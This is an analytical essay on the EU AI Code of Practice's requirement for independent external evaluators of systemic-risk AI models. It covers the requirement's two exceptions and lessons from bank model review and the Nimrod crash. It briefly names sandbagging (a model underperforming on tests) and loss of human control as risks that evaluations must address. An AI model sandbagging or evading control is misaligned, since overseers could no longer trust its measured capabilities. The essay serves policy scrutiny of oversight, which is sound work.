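# Independent external evaluators in the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: can outsiders challenge a developer's safety claims?

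## The EU code and the testing of the most capable AI models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. It sets out a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the final text on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with input from more than 1,000 AI developers, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). For the most capable models, signatories commit to having qualified outsiders test the model alongside their own staff, with two exceptions.

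### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into a wide range of products, from chatbots to AI agents that carry out work over many steps (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the lower limit for such models at 10^23 arithmetic operations in training. Every developer of a model above that limit must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

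A much smaller group counts as systemic-risk models. Their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so they could cause harm on a large scale. Nobody can determine a model's capabilities from its specifications alone, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Regulators presume that a model belongs to the group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower limit.

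The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had doubts about using computing power as a stand-in. Their statement appears with the chapter's full text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but by the estimates they cited, hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider criteria other than computing power, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

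Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. As CSET points out, the Act leaves it unclear what assessing and reducing a systemic risk means in practice. Article 55 doesn't specify how thoroughly to test a model or what to do about a worrying result. The Code is meant to answer those questions.

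The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and contains the commitments on testing.

### What a signature is worth

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act. The legal effect is narrow. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. Signatories can therefore expect a more predictable regulator and less paperwork.

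CSET calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", and Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls it a "presumption of compliance". Both phrases claim too much, because Article 55(2) of the Act attaches the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For codes of practice, the article provides only that developers may rely on them to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. In the objectives of its official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", though that statement alone would not rule out a presumption that the regulator could rebut.

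So a signatory offers its adherence to the code as evidence, which the regulator may still find insufficient. Appointing an outside evaluator and filing its report does not prove that a company assessed the risk properly.

Developers that do not sign the Code are still bound by the Act. They must show compliance by other adequate means, such as a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they work. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and one that opts out of a chapter can no longer use the Code to show compliance with the duties that chapter covers.

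### Who has signed

The Commission's list of signatories in late 2026 has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It separately lists xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The list does not include Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

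The list of signatories has changed since an earlier version of the Commission's page, which had 28 names besides xAI. Eight of those have gone and one new name, AI Studio Delta, has joined. The departures were small organisations such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so the coverage of the leading developers has stayed the same. The total is a poor measure of how many companies have taken on the testing commitments, because a developer that neither has a systemic-risk model nor intends to build one may sign the safety chapter but does not need to.

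### The AI Office

The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Office had no enforcement powers for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which developers could work with the Office to meet the standards. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

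Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more details about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

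### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do despite its safeguards. For example, a developer may want to know whether its model would give real help to someone trying to produce a dangerous pathogen. The cheapest test is a set of questions about the laboratory steps at which beginners usually fail. Specialists write the questions and answers, and testers mark the model's answers against theirs.

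A high mark shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it or that the same facts were hard to find with a web search. A human uplift study addresses these questions more directly. The testers recruit people with no specialist training and randomly divide them into two groups, one with the model and the internet and the other with the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, which might be a written plan or a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. Specialists then grade the work without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of how much the model helped.

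Even a design this simple involves choices that can change the result. One is how to score refusals, since developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. According to Martino Lena, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, reasoning that the model might well be capable and merely declining. This risked overstating the danger, but counting refusals as failures could have understated what the model could do for anyone who got around its refusals.

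Testers may also badly underestimate a model if they ask each question only once, in plain words. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance by rewording prompts, adding tools, allowing more computing time or training the model further. Signatories commit to elicitation at least as strong as a realistic wrongdoer could manage. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during a test.

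The Code sets three further requirements for the quality of this work. Results must be accurate within the test (internal validity), they must be a fair guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. An uplift study with ten participants would struggle to meet the first requirement, and one whose task barely resembles real laboratory work would struggle to meet the second. Competent teams can disagree in good faith about whether a study meets these requirements, which is one reason to want more than one team.

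### From a test result to a release

An evaluation is one input to a longer process, which signatories must complete at least before they place the model on the market, and it does not settle whether a company may release its model. Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document that sets out how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. It must have this framework in place at least two weeks before the release. During development, the signatory also runs lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training.

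The full process starts with identifying the risks. Signatories must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Developers add any other risks they identify themselves, and for each risk they write scenarios of how it could cause harm. A pathogen scenario might involve a person with some university training in biology, a modest budget and several months to spare.

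The next step is analysis, which includes the evaluations, among them those by outsiders. The signatory combines the evaluation results with information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or just a single word, such as "moderate".

The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers that it has described and justified in its Framework. The tiers are defined mainly by what a model can do. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. In the pathogen example, a signatory might place a model in a lower tier if it adds little to what textbooks offer, and in a higher one if it guides a beginner through steps that normally take a trained specialist. The signatory must also leave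 a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

If the risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, strengthen the safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. For example, it might train the model to refuse more requests about biology and add a filter that blocks suspicious ones. New evaluations would then have to test whether those safeguards withstand attempts to break them.

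The results go into the Model Report, in which a signatory describes its risk assessment and safeguards to the AI Office. The signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also supplies all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that a reader can form an independent view. It must explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators' findings informed that decision.

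The AI Office receives this report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim report by then and the full version up to 15 business days later. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model. The public sees less than the Office does, because signatories have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET regards this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

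The company defines the tiers, measures its own model against them and judges the result. CSET sees some protection in the requirement to define tiers in advance, because a signatory cannot then quietly relax them when a launch date approaches. Martino Lena is less reassured because the signatory also has wide discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarises, makes the related complaint that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Tiers fixed in advance constrain a company only as far as its measurements are sound. A weak uplift study can keep a dangerous model in a low tier even if the Framework doesn't change.

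An outside evaluator joins the process at that point. An evaluator who runs the pathogen test with more skill or suspicion than the company did might find that the model gives much more help than the company believed. That finding could move the model into a tier where the company's own rules forbid release without stronger safeguards. Or the company might appoint an evaluator, attach the findings to the Model Report, add a paragraph on how it considered them, and launch on the planned date. Does adding outside evaluators make the process a test of safety, or does it only add another requirement to complete?

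## What a challenge function is

A challenge function is a role whose holder is responsible for questioning a safety claim and has the means to get it changed. The idea is older than AI regulation, and bank supervisors and safety engineers have each developed a version. A fatal air accident shows what can happen when the role exists formally but not in practice.

### Effective challenge in banking

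Banks use quantitative models to estimate things they can't observe directly, such as how many borrowers will default next year. A bad assumption in such a model can cost a bank a lot of money, and the people who made the assumption may be the last to notice. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued guidance on this problem in a letter known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. According to the letter, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

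A reviewer who finds a flaw in a bank's model and describes it in a memo has done critical analysis. Under the 2011 definition, the challenge is effective only if the reviewer can also get the bank to correct the model or restrict its use.

Three US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance on 17 April 2026, as announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but describes its basis differently. Under it, challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence within the organisation to effect change.

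"Independence" has replaced "incentives", which are what a reviewer gains or loses by finding a fault. Independence concerns the reviewer's position. An employee in a separate department may look independent on an organisation chart but still receive a bonus that depends on the product's launch.

The concept of a challenge function carries over to AI, but the 2026 guidance itself has no direct force for AI developers and little for banks. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered them too new and fast-changing.

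The challenge function doesn't carry over perfectly from banking to AI. A bank's reviewers can compare a model's predictions with what later happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the error is hard to dispute. Nobody has a comparable record of pathogen attacks carried out with AI help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI. An outsider who challenges a claim about such risks therefore has to argue mostly about assumptions and test design. That takes more skill, and it leaves the company freer to treat the finding as one opinion among several.

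### The independent safety assessor

Railway, submarine and power station projects have a related role, the independent safety assessor. The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), guidance backed by several British engineering bodies, defines the assessor's work as judging whether a system meets its safety requirements and whether those requirements are adequate for the planned use. The assessor forms this judgement separately from everyone who designs, develops or operates the system.

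Safety assessment is a form of challenge because the assessor judges whether the requirements themselves are adequate. An evaluator who confirms that a model scored below the boundary of one of the developer's risk tiers has checked one requirement. A safety assessor would also ask whether the boundary was in the right place.

The role of independent safety auditor came to British defence from the nuclear industry. Adelard, the consultancy that wrote an interim defence standard for the directorate in charge of submarines, says the standard's authors drew on their experience at the state electricity company during the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The company's health and safety department scrutinised safety independently of operations, up to board level, and dealt with the nuclear regulator. Defence had no statutory regulator, so the authors gave the role part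 of a regulator's job as well. Late in the drafting, the title changed from "assessor" to "auditor". The two words suggest different jobs, since an auditor might only check records.

The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) treats hiring the assessor as a safety responsibility in its own right, because both the assessor and the contracted work must be fit for purpose. In AI, the developer usually does the hiring, so the company being assessed has a large influence on the quality of the assessment.

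### Other work that outsiders do

Outsiders do a lot of useful work for AI developers besides challenging their safety claims. To see the differences, we can return to the pathogen test and suppose that the developer has concluded the risk is acceptable.

| Activity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is a specific claim true? | An outsider reruns the developer's test questions and gets the same score. |
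| Certification | Does the model meet a set standard? | An approved body runs a fixed list of biology tests and issues a certificate. |
| Red teaming | Can an attacker make the safeguards fail? | Testers try to get past the filter that blocks questions about pathogens. |
| Advice | How could the developer do better? | A virologist helps the developer write harder questions. |
| Challenge | Is the developer's conclusion right? | An evaluator argues that the questions were too easy, shows that the model also answers harder ones, and presses the developer to move it to a higher risk tier. |

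The same people may do several of these jobs, and a challenger will often need results from the others. For example, a successful attack on the filter is strong evidence against a claim that the filter makes the model safe. But a red team that only gives the developer a list of attacks leaves the developer to interpret them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, makes a similar distinction. Outside assessors can use different methods to check a developer's safety conclusions. They can also supplement its staff, for instance by designing a test in a specialised field or helping during a busy period, which has less to do with evaluating the developer's claims. A developer that hires outsiders only to supplement its staff gains capacity but does not have its claims challenged.

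The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US nonprofit that works on digital rights, recommends matching the independence and specificity of an assessment to its goals. An outsider who is going to dispute the developer's conclusion needs more independence than an adviser, who can work better in close contact with the developer. The Center also warns against pursuing specific, narrow checks at the expense of broader inquiry, although it grants that they can be good at prompting action and holding people to account. A compliance audit, which some laws require of AI developers, is usually a check of this kind.

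### The four conditions

An outside evaluator needs four things to act as a challenger. Three come almost directly from the bank guidance:

- **Independence** covers both the 2011 guidance's "incentives" and the 2026 guidance's "independence". The evaluator must be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and must not lose by it.
- **Capacity** is competence plus the time, staff and computing power to use it. A brilliant virologist with two days and a small budget can't run an uplift study.
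- **Influence** means that someone with power over the decision has to take the finding seriously.

The fourth is access. The bank guidance covers it only briefly because the typical reviewer works inside the bank and can ask to see the model. It comes up for models bought from a vendor, which may withhold the code, data or methodology, so the bank has to validate a product it can only partly see. External evaluators of AI models start in that position.

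The conditions partly conflict. An evaluator who gets deeper access may have to work closely with the developer's staff, accept the developer's confidentiality terms and maintain a good relationship with it to be invited back, all of which can weaken independence. A large budget increases capacity, but can also weaken independence if the money comes from the developer.

The four conditions also leave out who decides which claims are open to challenge. This matters because an evaluator could have all four and still use them on a minor question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring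 audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The concern about protecting companies is largely about independence and influence, while the other two are about scope.

### The Nimrod case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct.

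The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out a system's hazards and the argument that they are under control. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as "independent advisor".

The executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how little that arrangement achieved. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire risk from the duct. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The project team didn't read the reports carefully and later rated the duct hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent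 questions, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have caught the duct hazard and prevented the loss. BAE replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is a fair point about the source of the fuel, which Haddon-Cave also described only in terms of likelihood, but it doesn't explain the open hazards.

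QinetiQ met more of the four conditions than its performance suggests. It had some access, because BAE's reports existed and checking them was part of its role. It had some influence, because refusing to sign would at least have raised questions. It fell short on capacity because it sent a badly prepared person to the key meeting.

QinetiQ's independence is harder to judge. It was separate from BAE, but it depended heavily on the ministry whose project team wanted the safety case finished. The Register (2007), a technology news site, quotes the National Audit Office's finding that the ministry supplied about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, most of it without competition. The ministry still owned 19% of the company. These figures date from after the handover, and the review's summary does not attribute the failure to money. The ministry also had good reason to want to know about a fire risk,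 because it flew the aircraft.

QinetiQ most clearly lacked a definite task. It never clarified its role, and the project team failed to properly appoint the Independent Safety Advisor who was supposed to audit the safety case. The general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years, also discouraged challenge. The four conditions make challenge possible, but somebody must also have the job of doubting the claim and know that they have it.

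The problem went beyond one aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. He cited the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who argued that a good safety case needs one person skilled at developing it and another skilled at criticising its assumptions, and that the critic's skills are too often missing. He also recalled a former railway inspector telling the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail accident that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The inspector attributed this partly to a lack of skill and partly to a belief that only a compliance audit was required.

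Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", because an author who sets out to show that something is safe will tend to succeed. The Model Report has the same weakness, since the signatory must justify why its model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must also state when that justification would no longer hold, which works against this tendency, but the signatory writes that part too.

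### The argument for outside evaluators

The case for bringing in outsiders has four premises:

1. Developers have reasons to pass their own tests.
2. Outsiders lack those reasons.
3. Outsiders can find what insiders miss or play down.
4. Their findings change decisions.

The motive in the first premise also exists in other industries. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* compares AI testing to emissions tests for cars. A car maker needs to pass, and it wants to pass with the cars it would like to sell, which may have big engines. An AI developer is in a similar position if a bad result on a pathogen test would mean new safeguards and a later launch. On coding or mathematics tests, the developer wants high scores because they attract customers. The premise therefore gives most reason to scrutinise tests of dangerous capabilities, where weak elicitation is enough to produce a reassuring result.

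Developers can reply that they know their models best and that they bear the cost of failures.

Even Haddon-Cave, who made independence one of his main principles, supports the point about knowledge. He criticised outside consultants who wrote safety cases for aircraft they might never have seen, and he wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major role. A railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". But both were talking about who should write a safety case, not who should check it. Haddon-Cave's review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry's procurement arm, Defence Equipment & Support, describes as a source of independent regulation and assurance. So the developer's superior knowledge is a good reason for it to do the first assessment and to share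 what it knows with whoever checks the result, but not a reason to skip the check.

The point about cost holds for failures that show up quickly and can be traced to the developer. For example, a developer whose model leaks customers' data will lose customers. The point is much weaker for systemic risks. A pathogen attack would mostly hurt people with no connection to the developer, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and investigators might never establish which model had helped. The developer, however, starts earning revenue as soon as it launches the model.

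Developers don't always shade their results. OpenAI erred on the side of caution when it counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes. But the premise doesn't require bad faith. Many people around the Nimrod safety case seem to have sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe, and that belief was enough to make them stop looking for problems. A developer with a reassuring result and a launch date has similar reasons to stop looking.

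A company could still give the job of challenge to its own staff, as banks do. The Code does not use the phrase "challenge function", but two of its measures come close to the idea. Under Measure 8.1, signatories divide up the responsibility for systemic risk. One way to satisfy the measure includes assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Someone must also provide "assurance", which means telling the board or a similar independent body whether the company's risk processes and measures are adequate. Internal auditors can do this, with outside help "as appropriate". Judging adequacy can involve more than checking paperwork, but a company could provide assurance without anyone disputing a particular conclusion about a particular model.

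Samwald and colleagues use "challenge" to mean scrutiny only in Measure 8.3 of the Code, which covers risk culture. The measure lists "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk" as one possible sign of a healthy culture, along with leaders who set the right tone, and incentives and independence for the staff who assess risk. The list resembles the guidance on risk culture from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which has headings for tone from the top, accountability, effective challenge and incentives. The Code is looser on challenge, because its signs are only examples and a company can allow its staff to challenge a decision without promising that anyone will do so or that it will listen.

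The claim that outsiders don't share the developer's motives assumes that they are independent. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* says outside evaluations are valuable partly because they are independent of company interests. But not all evaluators are independent. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on money from the companies they evaluate.

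Outsiders' ability to find what insiders miss depends on their access and capacity. They could find such things even if developers were unbiased, because a second team with different methods may catch an honest mistake. Someone who doesn't suspect developers of bias can therefore still favour external evaluation, but would worry less about who pays the evaluator and more about whether the evaluator is competent.

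Whether findings change decisions depends on the reviewer's influence, and the Code gives an outside evaluator much less influence than the bank guidance expects a reviewer to have. A bank's reviewer should have enough standing to get a faulty model changed. The Code requires a signatory to explain what part the findings played in its decision, but leaves the decision to the signatory.

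## The duty to use outside evaluators and its two exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, with two exceptions. The duty does not apply if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that already counts as safe, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

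### What the duty requires

Outside tests come "in addition to" internal ones, so neither can replace the other, however expert the testers are. Both must meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation, and the developer must give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time to meet those standards.

The duty and its exceptions apply separately to each systemic risk. A cybersecurity firm's report on hacking does not satisfy the duty for pathogens, although one organisation may cover several risks if it has the expertise. If a new model is better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at biology, its developer may be exempt for biology but still need outside evaluators for hacking. The appendix does not set a minimum number of evaluators.

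To be qualified, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets if their work requires access to them. The developer may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, it could train its next model to answer the evaluators' questions harmlessly.

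The duty applies to the full risk assessment before a release. A signatory must also update that assessment if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or a large change in the model's capabilities. It can keep the parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so an update won't always involve a new outside evaluation. The lighter tests during development don't have to involve outsiders. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before Appendix 3.5 requires outside testing.

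### Similarly safe or safer models

Developers release many models that add little risk, such as a smaller and cheaper version of an existing one. Testing each of them from scratch would use up evaluators' time for little benefit. The Code therefore allows a developer to compare a new model with a "safe reference model". Under the criteria that Samwald and colleagues set out in Appendix 2.1, a model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

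- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model:

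- After identifying the risks, the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

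The signatory may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

These criteria do not require proof of safety, although the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no reason to think it unsafe. According to the drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the most advanced models on the EU market at that time included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

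The rule on knowledge of the reference model is stricter. Under the Code, a developer counts as knowing enough about its own models. It counts as knowing enough about another company's model only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). A developer would therefore struggle to use a competitor's closed model as its reference. A model whose parameters anyone can download is more plausible, but the parameters alone may not be enough.

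The outcome of the benchmark test depends heavily on which benchmarks the developer picks. If the reference model and the new model both score 98% on an easy test, their scores show very little about which is more dangerous. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude tests that have become too easy, but the developer still makes the selection.

If a model qualifies for the exception, the signatory must still evaluate it internally and carry out the rest of the risk assessment. The signatory doesn't have to get an outside evaluation before release, give outsiders access after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory also doesn't have to update that report every six months.

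### How small increases could add up

Comparing each model with the one before it can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a developer uses a benchmark to measure knowledge of dangerous biology and treats any gap of up to two percentage points as negligible. External evaluators tested its model A, which answered 50% of the questions correctly. Each of the next five models scores two percentage points higher than the last, so the fifth scores 60%, even though the developer treated each increase as negligible.

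| Model | Score | Increase on previous model | Increase on model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | – |
| B | 52% | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | 54% | 2 points | 4 points |
| D | 56% | 2 points | 6 points |
| E | 58% | 2 points | 8 points |
| F | 60% | 2 points | 10 points |

A two-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. With 600 questions, two equally capable models would by chance differ by at least that much about half the time. A ten-point gap would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, so model F is almost certainly more capable than model A, even though no single step looked significant.

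The Code may allow a developer to release a chain of models, A to F, with an outside evaluation only of A. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment for every systemic-risk model before release, so model B must go through one. If the developer finds B's risks acceptable and the AI Office receives its Model Report, B seems to meet the conditions for a reference model. Appendix 2.1 does not require outsiders to have evaluated the reference model. Model C could then rely on B, D on C, and so on up to F.

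A stricter reading would break this chain. The end of Appendix 2.2 gives a developer whose reference model loses that status six months to find another reference or complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. This wording implies that outside evaluation is part of the full assessment and that an exempt model has not undergone it. If so, B never had a full assessment and can't be a reference. The developer would have to compare C with A, find a gap of four points, and use outside evaluators. C could then serve as the reference for D, but E would need outside evaluation again. Outsiders would therefore test two of the five later models instead of none.

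The text doesn't settle which reading is right. A developer can reasonably argue that B completed every step that applied to it. But the Code tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and that favours the stricter reading.

Even on the looser reading, several rules limit the drift. Because the code requires a wide safety margin, measurement error should count against the exception. A developer that took this seriously wouldn't treat a two-point increase on a noisy test as a tie. It could use a test with 2,400 questions, for example, on which equally capable models would differ by two points or more only about one time in six. A developer also can't use a model as a reference if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. This condition depends on the reference model's actual level of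 risk, whereas the comparison with the previous model doesn't measure the total increase.

The developer's own risk tiers are another limit, because they stay the same from one release to the next. If the next tier began at 58%, model E would reach it and the developer would have to respond, although the developer takes that measurement itself.

### When the search for an evaluator fails

The other exception covers a developer that looks for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any. It must have made "early search efforts" and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days, or about four weeks. The Code also treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, so a developer that completes the search before beginning the evaluation has to start at least eight weeks before release.

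A shortage of evaluators is plausible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. But a search can also fail because the developer offers too little pay or sets confidentiality terms that are too strict for an evaluator to accept. Better terms might have produced an appointment, but the Code doesn't specify what fee the developer must offer, how much notice it must give, or which contract terms are reasonable. The AI Office could object that such a search was not a real effort, but it would have to examine the offer as well as the outcome.

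A developer that uses this exception must take account of the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This can change the decision if the model is close to the limit. Suppose that in the biology example a higher risk tier begins at 65%, and that the developer normally leaves a margin of four points. It would accept a score of up to 61%, so model F passes with 60%. If the developer adds two points to the margin because no outsider has checked the result, the highest score it accepts falls to 59% and F fails. The developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model.

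Model A, at 50%, would pass with or without the adjustment, so the missing evaluation would not affect its release. The developer chooses the size of the adjustment and the Code sets no minimum, so the developer could add half a point instead of two and release F as planned. A developer whose model is near the limit has an incentive to keep the adjustment small, and a missing outside check is most worrying for those models.

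### The written justification

If a developer used no outside evaluator, Measure 7.4 requires it to explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions for one of the exceptions. If it relied on a reference model, Measure 7.3 also requires it to show how both models satisfy the criteria in Appendix 2. A developer that appointed an evaluator must explain its choice.

The duty to use outside evaluators applies to each risk, but Measure 7.4 requires a justification only if "no independent external evaluator was involved". Suppose a developer hires outsiders to test for hacking risks but fails to find anyone to test for loss of control. Read literally, the measure does not require an explanation for the missing tests, because the developer did involve an evaluator. A careful developer would still explain the omission, because the measure's purpose suggests an explanation is due and the AI Office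 can ask for records of key decisions.

The justification may also arrive after the release, if the developer qualifies to send an interim report first. The interim report has to describe whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed, but it does not have to include the justification under Measure 7.4. The Office could therefore learn on launch day that no outside evaluator had tested a model, and wait up to three weeks to find out why.

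### Outside evaluators after release

Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers the period after release. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also give evaluators access to the models' written chains of reasoning, if the models produce them. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

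The measure also protects evaluators. The developer may not take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow rules such as not misusing confidential user data. The developer may delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, for example if publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

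Similarly safe or safer models are also exempt from the duty to offer access after release, but a developer that found no evaluator before release must still offer it. This access only partly makes up for the missing evaluation, because the developer doesn't have to ensure that anyone carries one out, and the model is already in use by the time anyone finds a problem.

### From the first draft to the final text

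The duty changed considerably during drafting. In November 2024, the first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, for instance by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The passage, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, contained no exceptions. The testing was meant to assess risks more accurately and provide assurance to people outside the company. The article also questioned whether the AI Office had the expertise to test such models.

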